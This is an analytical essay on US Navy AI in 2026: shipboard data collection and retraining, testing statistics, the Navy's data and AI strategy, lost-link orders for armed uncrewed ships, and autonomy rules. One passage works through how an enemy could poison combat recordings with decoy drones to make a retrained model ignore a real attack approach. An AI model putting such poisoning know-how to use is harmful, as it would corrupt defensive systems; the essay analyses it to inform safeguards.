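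The 2026 war with Iran must have given the Navy many more recordings. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) quotes the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, who wrote in July that US naval forces had defeated "hundreds of drones, cruise missiles, and ballistic missiles" from Iran and its proxies that year. He did not break the total down by type of weapon or say how many attacks got through, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The total also does not show how often crews approved each shot rather than letting the system fire automatically. The AI that drew attention during the war was Anthropic's language model Claude, which the US military reportedly used for target analysis and strike planning, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Planning a strike does not involve the 90-second deadlines of ship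 defence.

### From a data recorder to five destroyers

The Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK) records what a ship's sensors pick up and prepares the recordings for training. It is the Navy's clearest attempt to build a learning loop aboard ship. Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company that also makes software for driverless vehicles, delivered the first kit in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026).

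In its announcement of DECK, Applied Intuition (2026) describes "offboard" curation and retraining, so people ashore choose the data and produce a new model, which then goes back to the ship. The model aboard stays the same between updates. Retraining ashore is safer, because a ship that retrained its own models would soon be running software that nobody had tested. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports that John Phelan, then secretary of the Navy, claimed in February that DECK turns ships into "learning systems, not static platforms", which is misleading if it suggests that a model learns while the ship is under way.

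Accounts differ on whether DECK also ran a model at sea. Applied Intuition announced in March that DECK had detected and classified objects in real time. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, the company said the prototype had collected thousands of hours of camera and sensor data without running production AI aboard. These accounts could both be accurate if the ships carried only experimental models. DECK is therefore best regarded as a trial of data collection.

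Its successor, the Intelligent Perception System (IPS), is meant for daily use. On 22 October 2026 Applied Intuition announced a production contract to put IPS on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, which the Navy has not named. The Vanguard USA cites a Breaking Defense report that values the contract at $25 million. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes a learned model that uses shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. The system labels the vessels on the picture, warns the bridge crew about any on a dangerous course, and keeps a digital record of sightings that replaces paper logs. When the satellite link and security rules allow, the ship sends useful clips ashore for training, and it can receive new models without a port visit.

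A system that warns the crew about other vessels counts as advice on the delegation scale, and it is a sensible first use of machine learning on a warship. In 2017 two American destroyers collided with merchant ships within ten weeks, and 17 sailors died. A warning system that misses one vessel in a hundred could still help, as long as lookouts continue to keep watch themselves.

Jason Brown, who manages Applied Intuition's defence business, compared DECK to the collection of data for driverless cars, which he called "a solved problem". The comparison works well for recognising vessels, because merchant ships are common, every voyage produces thousands of pictures of them, and most broadcast their identity. It is weaker for missile attacks, because a navy cannot arrange more of them to collect data, as a car company can record more near-collisions by putting more cars on the road. Enemies,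 unlike pedestrians, also study the software to find ways to defeat it.

### How close the loop comes to the weapons

The Aegis updates brought lessons from Red Sea data into the software that controls weapons, although people, rather than a model, drew those lessons. IPS will retrain a model on data from ships, but the output is shown on screens. Neither Naval Today nor The Vanguard USA describes any connection between IPS and weapon control.

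The system could still affect a decision to fire. Naval Today reports that crew in the combat information center will also see the detected vessels, their classifications and their predicted movements. If a small boat approaches at 30 knots and IPS labels it a fishing vessel, the officer deciding whether it is attacking may well wait longer than without the label. A wrong label could therefore delay the ship's response by half a minute, even if IPS has no connection to the gun.

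The company also has larger ambitions. In its March announcement, it criticizes the Navy's prototype autonomous systems for relying on manual processes "to identify targets, assess threats, and cue engagements", and presents DECK as a remedy. The computers, sensor connections and update channel that IPS installs could later support other detection models. In April 2026 the shipbuilder HII (2026) agreed to work with Applied Intuition on "Warship OS", an operating system meant to bring data and AI to every system on a ship. They will begin with uncrewed vessels and have agreed only to explore using it on crewed warships.

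Another American project, AMMO, retrains the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports the Navy's contract with Domino Data Lab, whose article *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims a cycle of six days. That is the vendor's figure, but it is believable for a narrow task. A mine stays where it is, so a diver or a second drone can go back to check what the object was, which is impossible with a missile that has exploded.

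### Collecting and labelling the data

Combat data can't be fed back into ships' software if the recordings never leave the ship. In August 2025 the Navy's chief data and AI officer, Stuart Wagner, said that much of the data from ships and aircraft stayed aboard and that nobody ever looked at it. Combat aircraft often record over the previous flight's data. Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025) also reports Wagner's remark that flying a hard drive to the United States is often faster than transmitting its contents. Sending 10 terabytes of recordings over a satellite link that carries 10 megabits per second, for example, would take about 93 days.

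Most ships can send engineers only some of their data, and software usually selects it. If the software selects only clips in which the model detected something, engineers will see the model's false alarms but not the boats it missed, unless a sailor reports them. Random samples of footage with no detections would reveal some of the missed boats, but ships would also have to send many hours of footage showing only waves.

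The people and equipment aboard a ship can do little of this work. A U.S. Naval Institute account of the Data Science at Sea programme calls a ship "in many ways" the worst place in the Navy for data science. The programme started without assigned posts and relied on volunteers, including a junior officer with some computing skills and a civilian data scientist.

Someone then has to label each recording with what the object was. Most merchant ships are easy to label because they broadcast their name and type. Vessels that switch off or falsify the broadcast are harder to label, and they are often the ones a warship most needs to recognise. A model trained only on ships that broadcast accurately may learn very little about these vessels.

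Labels from combat are less reliable, because shooting down a target destroys the best evidence of what it was. If a crew fires at a drone that would have turned away, the recording will probably enter the training data labeled as an attack. Corrections can also come late. The Gettysburg's error came to light at once because two airmen were in the water, but if the aircraft had been uncrewed, there might have been nobody to report it. Software retrained every week could have passed such a mistake on to other ships before an investigator found it.

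### Retraining on a few attacks

Even hundreds of shootdowns make a small and lopsided training set. Engineers can repeat the rare cases, add simulated ones or penalise mistakes on them more heavily, but a model that gets better at the common attack can get worse at a rare one. The following figures, which are invented, compare a model before and after retraining on recordings of drones:

| | Old model misses | New model misses |
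|---|---|---|
| 900 attack drones | 45 (5%) | 18 (2%) |
| 100 anti-ship missiles | 1 (1%) | 5 (5%) |
| All 1,000 attacks | 46 (4.6%) | 23 (2.3%) |

The new model halves the overall error rate but misses five times as many missiles, each of which could do far more damage than a drone. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would recommend the update. Testers therefore have to set a separate error limit for each kind of attack before they see the results.

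Conditions change too. A model trained on camera images from the bright, hazy Red Sea may do badly in Norwegian winter darkness. An infrared sensor loses contrast when a hull and the water behind it are close to the same temperature. The enemy's behaviour changes most, since an opponent who loses every drone on one route will choose another.

An opponent who knows that a navy retrains its models on combat recordings can also try to corrupt those recordings. Suppose ships have recorded 12 contacts that approached low from the coast and then turned in, and 10 were attacks. A model trained on these recordings would put the chance that such an approach is an attack at 83 per cent. The enemy then sends 48 cheap drones that fly the same path and turn back at 30 km. Only 10 of the 60 recorded approaches are now attacks, or 17 per cent, so after the next update the model will treat the approach as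 mostly harmless, and the enemy can launch the real attack. People also get used to false alarms, but an officer may wonder why anyone would send 48 drones to do nothing. Frequent retraining makes this trick easier because the enemy doesn't have to wait as long for the false data to affect the model.

### How many trials an update needs

Suppose a model fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, testers need so many trials that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

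0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. If the model fails once, the testers need 473 trials in total to make the same claim. To claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 trials without a failure.

A navy that ran one live-target trial a day would need almost ten months to complete 299 trials. To fit them into a six-day update cycle, it would have to run about 50 a day, so fast updates depend on simulation. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst, argues in JED's *How Adaptation Defines Modern Military Competition* (2026) that American forces will not adapt quickly until they "virtualize more of the test and evaluation process". He also wants to gather test data from deployed units instead of waiting for a place on a range.

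Simulated trials are cheap, but they are often not independent. If testers run ten kinds of attack 30 times each, with slightly different waves, they get 300 results. In the worst case, all 30 runs of each kind succeed or fail together, and the 300 results are only as informative as ten independent trials. Even after a perfect score, the failure rate could then be as high as 26 per cent, as with ten live targets. Navies can never run enough live trials to measure a small failure rate directly, so live trials are most useful for checking the simulator's assumptions.

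Choosing among several models weakens the evidence further. Suppose engineers train 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, and give each its own 299 trials. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes all of its trials. If the team reports only that model, its perfect score is much weaker evidence than it appears. The model needs to be tested again on new trials that the engineers have never seen.

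The 299 trials are evidence only about the version tested, so every update raises the same difficulty again. Some of that evidence can carry over if engineers run both versions on the same inputs and count how often the outputs differ. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old one's plus the rate at which the two disagree. If the old version passed all 299 trials and the two versions then agree on 2,995 new and independent attacks, engineers can be at least 90 per cent confident that the new version's failure rate is below about 1.1 per cent. They do not need to know the right answers to make this comparison, so late labels do not delay it.

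Checking that an updated model gives the same answers as the old one works only for cases that the update was supposed to leave alone. An update that corrects something must change some answers, and those need their own trials. The cases compared must also be attacks, because agreement on a million fishing boats is no evidence of how the new model handles missiles. Engineers can collect realistic inputs by running the new model on ships and recording its answers without showing them to anyone, though most of those inputs will also be ordinary traffic.

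After an update to the model, earlier tests of everything around it remain more useful than earlier tests of the model itself. If a fixed program prevents any launch without a human action, and the update does not change that program, the earlier tests of it still apply. This is a strong reason to keep the learned part of a combat management system small and separate from the part that releases weapons.

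### Approval, installation and rollback

New software needs an Authority to Operate before it can run on Pentagon networks, and the cybersecurity review behind this approval can take months. Wagner contrasted this delay with Ukraine, where he said each side counters the other's new techniques in less than 24 hours. He proposed letting analysts try new tools on isolated networks, or sandboxes, before the review is complete. A sandbox is a good place to develop an update, but a warship in action does not operate in isolation. The comparison with Ukraine is also only partly apt, because a bad update to a small drone may mean losing the drone, while one to a destroyer could endanger the roughly 300 people aboard.

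Somebody has to approve a model's performance separately from its cybersecurity, because a program free of malicious code can still fail to recognise a missile or mistake an airliner for a bomber. Whoever approves performance needs the model's results for each kind of attack.

Over several months, a crew may learn that the model often confuses fishing boats with patrol craft at dusk. An update installed at sea might fix that fault and introduce another, so the crew would keep checking the wrong cases. The captain should receive a short note with each update listing the cases in which the new model behaves differently, and should be able to hold the update until the crew has practised with it. The Navy could also install the update on one ship first. Two ships in the same group might then label the same contact differently for a while, which is a nuisance but can also alert officers to an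 error.

If the new model performs badly, the crew needs a way to restore the old one. Neither Naval Today nor The Vanguard USA mentions a rollback procedure for IPS. The simplest arrangement is to keep the old version aboard and let the captain restore it without approval from shore. Frequent false alarms would soon give the crew reason to do so. But rollback cannot make up for weak testing, because the crew would not discover a rare failure to detect a missile until the missile arrived, and restoring the old version would also remove any protection the update had added.

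### The July 2026 strategy

In July 2026 Cao signed the Navy's seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the Marine Corps. At its centre is a learning loop called the Bits2Effects Cycle. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists its five stages:

- Instrumentation and collection: sensors, weapons and vehicles record raw data automatically.
- Data transport: the data travel to processing centres, even when communications are poor.
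- Classification and access: software marks the data with their level of secrecy and controls who may use them.
- Development and analytics: engineers and operators work on the data with AI tools.
- Testing and employing effects: sailors receive software updates, tactics or "automated capabilities", and the results go back to the first stage.

The cycle covers both kinds of learning, because new tactics and retrained models both count as effects. The term "automated capabilities" is also broad enough to include software that controls weapons, although the published quotations do not specifically call for it. MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* reports that each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to find where data get stuck. A new Data and AI Adaptation Team will choose the most important cycles and report on them from the first quarter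 of fiscal 2027, which ends in December 2026.

The main measure of progress is Mean Time to Effect, the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response or adaptation. According to the strategy, speed matters because in a long war, "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". In *The Quick and the Dead*, written for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, Clark, Crone and Patt similarly argue that a force which adapts faster over repeated engagements can defeat one with better weapons. The Navy's experience in the Red Sea gives this some support, since it fielded improvements while the attacks continued.

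Mean Time to Effect measures how quickly a change arrives, not whether it is an improvement. An update that makes a ship worse at recognising missiles lowers the average just as much as an equally fast one that makes it better. A manager can also lower the average by shortening tests. Suppose a cycle takes 40 days: 1 to collect the data, 10 to move them, 8 to settle their classification, 7 to develop the update and 14 to test it. Halving the testing time reduces the total to 33 days. Keeping the tests at full length but cutting transport to 2 days and classification to 1 reduces it to 25.

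In 2025 Wagner complained mostly about transport, classification and approval, and several of the strategy's deadlines concern the first two. MeriTalk reports that by the second quarter of fiscal 2027 the Navy plans to automate security classification and demonstrate that operational data can travel from the field to its central systems. Much of the speed the Navy wants would therefore reduce safety very little. Where going faster does add risk, the Navy could protect safety by publishing a second figure next to the average, such as the share of updates it later had to withdraw.

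The strategy also brings language models aboard, and GovCIO Media & Research reports that the Navy plans to begin deploying generative AI on ships by the first quarter of fiscal 2027. These models, and agents that use them to carry out tasks, must keep working when an enemy jams or cuts the ship's communications, according to The Decoder, and sailors would build their own applications on top of them. A model on the ship's own computers can work without a link, but it cannot receive corrections until the link is restored. This hardly matters for drafting reports or searching manuals. It would matter more if a sailor's application summarised the tactical picture for an officer, because the summary could omit a critical track and no formal weapons test would have covered the application.

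In its most disputed sentence, the strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" under a "wartime footing". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what its makers and users intend, and The Decoder reads the sentence that way. It also reports that the Navy took the judgement from the Pentagon's wider AI strategy and placed it in a passage about risk assessments and organisational hurdles. "Alignment" may therefore refer partly to agreement among offices. The two meanings are quite different, but a commander who wanted to skip a test could cite the sentence under either reading.

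The judgement is too broad to be a general rule for all software. A faulty update to threat evaluation carries a much greater risk than a late update to a supply forecast. Even within ship defence, whether to install an update early depends on how well the current software works. If it cannot detect a new kind of drone, an update that detects half of them is probably worth installing early, as long as it does not damage performance against missiles. If the current software works, there is little to gain by hurrying. The Pentagon's timetable for commercial models leaves little room for such distinctions. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* cites a January 2026 memorandum with a "30-day AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to give the forces the newest models within a month of their release.

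### Decisions that move ashore

On a ship with a learning loop, people who never enter the operations room make some of the judgements that its officers used to make. In a loop like the one planned for IPS, the division would probably look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the captain can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which recordings to keep | Designers of the selection software | Report cases that it missed |
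| What each object was | Analysts or contractors ashore | Send corrections |
| Which mistakes matter most | Engineers and the programme office | Ask for a different balance |
| Whether the model is good enough | Testers and an approving official | Delay the update, if the rules allow |
| Whether to act on an alert | Officers aboard | Decide, or overrule them |

The captain formally keeps the final decision, but earlier decisions determine when the captain is asked to make it. Suppose a model estimates a 30 per cent chance that an approaching boat is hostile, and the software alerts the crew at 25 per cent. After complaints about false alarms, an engineer raises the threshold to 35 per cent. The same boat now approaches without an alert, so the officers have no advice to accept or overrule. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues more generally that AI adds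 lethality through data and decision systems, which shape how, when and whether forces use their weapons.

Lockheed Martin's engineers have always made choices that affect what an Aegis captain sees, and the development center ashore already advises on settings. Retraining adds more such choices and makes them harder to understand. It also gives influence to people with little naval authority, such as a contractor who makes a tactical decision, perhaps without noticing, by labeling armed fishing boats "fishing vessel" for consistency.

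The strategy would also change how the Navy approves updates. Cao ordered the Navy to set up an AI War Council by the end of 2026 that will, among other duties, "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on sharing and classifying data and deploying AI. The council would set the conditions before anyone knew what an update contained, much as an Aegis crew enters a doctrine statement before it knows which aircraft will appear. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that the department will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". If that level is the ship, captains would gain authority over updates, but they would also become responsible for accepting a model they cannot test, on the word of the people who built it.

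Retraining would make responsibility for an accident harder to trace, too. Fogarty could work from the Vincennes's own tapes. After a mistaken shot involving a retrained model, an investigator would also need the exact version aboard, its training data and labels, and the names of those who approved it. With weekly updates, a navy would have to keep 52 sets of these records a year for each model.

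## Armed ships without crews

An uncrewed ship that loses its radio link in battle has nobody aboard to watch the screens and turn the firing key, as a destroyer's captain still could. Whatever it does next, even if it does nothing, follows from instructions people gave it earlier. A navy can limit the software on a crewed ship to giving advice, but an uncrewed ship needs some automatic behaviour for the minutes or hours when nobody can reach it. If the ship is armed, the navy also has to decide whether that behaviour includes shooting.

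The US Navy plans to use large uncrewed vessels to carry sensors and extra missiles for its crewed ships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier plan for ships with 16 to 32 missile tubes and sometimes a few people aboard. Admiral Daryl Caudle, now head of the Navy, called that design "unaffordable" in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. The Navy then merged its medium and large programmes into one for cheaper vessels that carry weapons or sensors in containers.

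### Sailing, launching and choosing a target

In autonomous navigation, software steers the vessel along a route and avoids other ships. In remote firing, a person elsewhere chooses the target and sends the launch command. In autonomous firing, the vessel's software chooses the target and launches without human approval. A vessel that can cross an ocean autonomously may still need an officer's command to fire.

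Navigation is the most advanced autonomous function on these ships. Popular Science's *The US Navy launched a missile from a ghost ship. Wait, what?* reports that in October 2020 the test vessel Ranger sailed autonomously from the Gulf of Mexico to the US west coast, except in the Panama Canal, where it needed a human crew. Its sister ship Nomad later sailed up to 98 per cent of a 4,421-nautical-mile voyage autonomously, according to IFLScience's *Watch the Pentagon's Crewless Ghost Ship Launch a Missile*.

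Remote firing is the only way to control an uncrewed vessel's weapons that needs a working communications link at the moment of the shot. It keeps the decision with a person, but an enemy can prevent the shot by jamming the link. A navy that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to let the vessel fire by itself, even if the navy would prefer not to.

### The missile launch from Ranger

On 3 September 2021, the Pentagon released a video of Ranger launching an SM-6, a missile used against aircraft and ships. Janes reported that the test had probably taken place in late 2020, though people often date it to 2021. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021) describes a launcher that rises from a container on the back deck and fires one missile. The launcher holds four, according to The War Zone's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an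 SM-6 Missile*.

The Pentagon does not appear to have said who authorised the shot. Naval News' *What Future Armament and Role Options for the U.S. Navy’s LUSV?* (2021) could not establish whether Ranger had a crew aboard. There is no public evidence that Ranger detected the target, chose it or decided when to fire. It was a converted supply vessel without a destroyer's air-defence radar, so the target data probably came from elsewhere or was loaded into the missile before launch.

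Leidos vice president Steve Boraz, whose company makes Ranger's navigation software, mentioned this weapons demonstration in an interview for ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seeks Foreign Customers for LAVA Autonomy Platform* (2026). The article says the demonstration used autonomy, which may mean only that software steered the vessel while people controlled the launcher. The launch is good evidence that a containerised launcher works on a small ship, but it should not count as a case of autonomous firing.

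In a separate American test in April 2021, crewed and uncrewed systems tracked a target together, and a crewed destroyer, USS John Finn, launched a missile at it, according to the U.S. Navy (2021). If the Navy combined the arrangements used in the two tests, an officer could approve a shot from one uncrewed vessel at a target tracked by another, even though the officer's own ship supplied neither the sensor nor the weapon.

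### The Seahawk joins a carrier group

On 14 October 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the USS Theodore Roosevelt carrier group had become the first to deploy with a large uncrewed surface vessel. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) cites a person familiar with the ship who identified it as the 42-metre, 145-ton Seahawk. Its maker, Leidos, had announced on 8 September that the Seahawk was operating with the group. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) reports that the vessel had moved from experiments to the operational fleet in April.

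Most public information about how the Seahawk is controlled comes from Leidos. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports that the vessel works within the group's command network, avoids collisions and restricted areas by itself, and can switch to another communications path if the main one fails. In testing, it reached its waypoints without GPS. These functions all concern navigation and communication, and the company's published claims do not make clear how much of the software learns from data. Public information also does not show which ship controls the Seahawk or how many people supervise it.

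The Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Navy has not released the ship's current configuration. Boraz said in August that it was mainly doing surveillance, and OKDIARIO notes that Leidos does not claim it carries weapons. Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", which sounds more like an ambition than a description of the Seahawk. The deployment is therefore an operational use of autonomous navigation, but probably not of an armed uncrewed ship.

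### Losing contact during an attack

A spare link does not help if an enemy jams it too or sinks the ship at the other end. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) raised this problem in November, and the Navy does not seem to have published an answer.

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed ship with four anti-ship missiles and an automatic close-in gun is 40 km from the destroyer that controls it. At 2.00 pm an officer on the destroyer approves a strike on an enemy warship, to be launched at 2.10. At 2.04 the uncrewed ship loses every communications link. Its software cannot determine whether the cause is jamming, a broken antenna or the loss of the destroyer.

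At 2.06 a subsonic missile comes over the horizon, five metres above the sea. The uncrewed ship's radar is 10 metres above the water, half the height of the destroyer's radar in the earlier example, so it detects the missile at about 22 km instead of 28. That leaves 73 seconds before impact. Meanwhile, a helicopter that the group sent to find out why the ship has gone silent is flying towards the ship.

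The Navy could have given the ship any of four standing orders:

| Standing order | Incoming missile | Friendly helicopter | Strike due at 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Probably hits the ship | Safe | Cancelled |
| Defend itself | The gun fires at it | Depends on the rule | Cancelled |
| Continue the last task | Probably hits the ship | Safe | Goes ahead if the ship survives |
| Pass to another commander | May arrive before the handover | Safe unless the new commander errs | The new commander decides |

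Withdrawing carries the least risk of killing someone by mistake, and other ships can easily predict it. But it does nothing against the missile, because at 20 knots the ship moves only 750 metres in 73 seconds. An enemy who learned of the order could use a jammer to send the ship home, depriving the group of its missiles and radar when it most needed them. An uncrewed ship that will not shoot is also easy to board.

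Self-defence is the only order that reliably produces a response in time. The destroyer's crew could write a narrow rule beforehand, such as allowing the gun to fire only at objects approaching faster than 250 metres per second, flying below 100 metres and within 5 km. That rule would protect a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second, but it would also prevent the gun from firing at a slow attack drone. If the crew lowers the minimum speed to 40 metres per second to include drones, the helicopter's safety depends on its electronic identification, which failed to protect the Navy's own jets from the Gettysburg.

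The timing of the switch to automatic fire also matters. If the gun becomes automatic only after the link fails, the ship gains authority just as the officer loses the ability to stop it, and an enemy can trigger the switch by jamming. If the gun is already automatic, losing the link removes only the officer's veto, and the remote crew can at least observe how the firing rule works while the link is up.

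Firing in self-defence is also morally different for a ship without a crew. Navies accept some risk of a mistaken shot because a crew may die if their ship holds fire. An empty ship has no crew to save, so a one per cent chance of shooting down a helicopter with four people aboard is much harder to justify. However, the ship's sensors and missiles may be protecting crewed ships nearby, which is a good reason to defend it against an obvious missile but a weak one for firing at a doubtful contact.

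Continuing the last task prevents an enemy from stopping an operation by breaking the link. This is sensible for a patrol or a survey, where the worst outcome is usually wasted fuel. In the strike, however, the ship would act on a ten-minute-old approval that nobody could withdraw. The enemy warship could have surrendered, or a ferry could have moved into the area. At 25 knots, a target covers 4.6 km in the six minutes between the loss of contact and the launch. The Navy accepted a similar gap with the anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s, but only after a person had launched the missile. It could limit the danger by making each approval expire after, say, two minutes unless the officer renews it, but jamming would then cancel the strike.

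Passing control to another commander keeps a person in charge if the new commander has a working link, but the handover may take too long. If the ship waits 60 seconds after losing its link before it accepts a new commander, and that officer needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, the handover takes longer than the missile's flight. In this case the link has been dead for two minutes, so the wait is already over and a prompt handover could just succeed. A missile that appeared soon after the link failed would hit before the new commander was ready. A shorter wait would cause needless handovers whenever the signal dropped briefly.

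The new commander also may not know everything the old one knew, just as the Gettysburg's relieving watch did not know about the identification fault. If the destroyer is still afloat, two officers may each believe they control the uncrewed ship and give it different orders. The software would need a fixed order of succession and a way to reject commands from an enemy posing as the next in line.

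A navy can combine these orders by treating each function separately. The ship could cancel any strike and look for another commander, defend itself in the meantime under a narrow rule that covers only missiles, and withdraw if nobody answers. It would still be vulnerable to drones and boarding parties. That risk seems reasonable for a vessel with no one aboard, but less so if it carries dozens of missiles that an enemy could capture.

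### A frigate built around its people

Another way to reduce the problem is to keep people close to the uncrewed ships, because short-range links are harder to jam. In a 2026 article for CIMSEC, James Wirtz, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes designing the Navy's next frigate to do this. He argues that AI is good at the quantifiable parts of war, such as sorting sensor data and allocating weapons, but that human judgement on the spot is hard to replace. The frigate would therefore mainly contribute the people aboard, while the uncrewed vessels around it would supply most of the firepower.

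Wirtz suggests four changes to an existing idea for a simple frigate. It would carry reconnaissance and attack drones instead of piloted aircraft. The Navy would accept an "80-percent solution" at first and improve the ship in stages. The hull would have spare space, cooling and electricity for later equipment. The change most important for control is a separate battle staff, which would run the uncrewed vessels and deal with higher headquarters while the captain and crew ran the frigate and its own weapons.

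The separate staff is a good idea, because a captain defending the frigate would have little attention left for other ships. But Wirtz expects a few people to be enough initially, since it "should not be too hard" to keep track of a couple of autonomous vessels. That may be true on patrol, but if missiles approached four vessels at once and one officer took 10 seconds over each vessel, the last decision would come after 40 seconds. That would be soon enough against subsonic missiles, with 73 seconds of warning, but too late against missiles at Mach 2.5, with only 26. The frigate would also become an obvious target, because sinking it would cut off every vessel that depended on its staff.

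Kevin Eyer, the retired cruiser captain who also wrote about the Gettysburg, proposed the simple frigate. Wirtz quotes him as wanting a "horsed-up" Coast Guard cutter with a gun, short-range defensive missiles and perhaps anti-ship missiles, but "nothing more sophisticated". Eyer mainly wants to get American shipyards building again, and he would use the ship to inspect vessels, clear mines and show the flag. Wirtz calls his own changes minor, but a battle staff, extensive communications and spare electrical power all add cost, and he notes that the Navy's previous frigate programme ended after its price approached that of a destroyer. Eyer's version is more likely to get built, but it would leave the uncrewed ships under the control of destroyers or headquarters farther away.

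A year earlier, *Get the People Off the Boat* (Wirtz, 2025) had argued for a different approach, using totally autonomous naval platforms. The two positions are compatible if the frigate's staff only assigns tasks to vessels that fight by themselves. The people nearby would then not necessarily approve each shot, and the standing orders would matter as much as before.

### What the Navy and Congress have required

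The Navy's public statements mostly describe what it wants the vessels to do. The Department of the Navy (2021) told Congress that it would field systems able to work with "infrequent human interaction". Naval News quotes a description of the large vessel as operating with people in the loop, on the loop or "fully autonomously". The last phrase could refer to sailing, firing or both, so it does not establish who must approve a launch. The Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons also applies to these vessels.

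Congress has come closest to regulating their weapons. In 2020 a House committee proposed keeping weapons off large uncrewed vessels until the defense secretary certified that they would comply with the law of armed conflict. Military Times' *The Pentagon wants to forge ahead with robot warships* (2020) called it the second such restriction. The enacted version, in the U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), covers medium and large vessels. Before the Navy may install an offensive weapon, the defense secretary must certify two things and wait 30 days:

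- The vessel will operate lawfully and, in particular, obey the law of armed conflict. The secretary must explain in detail how it will do so.
- It is the most appropriate surface vessel for the military task, based on a study of the alternatives.

This would make the Pentagon explain how a vessel will avoid unlawful attacks but would not require a person to approve each shot. It also does not define "offensive". A close-in gun is presumably defensive, but an SM-6 can hit either an incoming aircraft or a ship. The Navy has carried out the study of alternatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2024 report. It is unclear whether any defense secretary has made the certification or whether the restriction still applies. If it does, its wording would cover an offensive weapon on the Seahawk, a medium vessel.

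Newer laws concentrate on the ships themselves. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, requires contracts for medium and large vessels to include a test in which the propulsion and electrical systems run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance. Another section bars construction contracts for the first version of the merged programme's vessel until the Navy certifies that the vessel will have no support systems for a crew. Neither section specifies who may fire the ships' weapons. The War Zone's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* explains that leaving out the support systems could reduce cost and speed up production. Leaving them out also makes it harder to put a few sailors aboard as a safeguard while the Navy learns how the weapons behave.

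In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act proposed a further condition, which would restrict deliveries of uncrewed vessels until the Navy settled how it would operate and employ them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Looks To Restrict USV Deliveries Without Navy CONOPS And Strategy*. The committee also wanted faster deployment (Williams, 2026, *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*). The House passed the wider bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July and sent it to the Senate (The National Law Review, 2026, *House Passes Historic NDAA Maritime Amendments*). If the condition becomes law, the Navy could use the required plan to specify who takes command when a controlling ship is lost, and which weapons remain active until then.

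## National rules and officers' views on delegation

Congress has tried to control which uncrewed vessels carry weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets the broader American policy on what a weapon may do without a person, and it covers both crewed and uncrewed ships. Britain, France and China have also published positions, and governments have discussed a common rule at the United Nations for more than ten years. The national texts are easiest to compare on three decisions: firing automatically at an incoming missile, firing at an unidentified aircraft, and attacking a ship beyond the horizon.

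### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect in January 2023 and revised a directive first issued in November 2012. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A weapon with an automatic mode can therefore comply if people exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the conditions for firing and switch it on. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

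The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, as Work does. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship. By these definitions, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is autonomous although its logic is fixed, while a missile system that uses a neural network to suggest targets to an officer is semi-autonomous.

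Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

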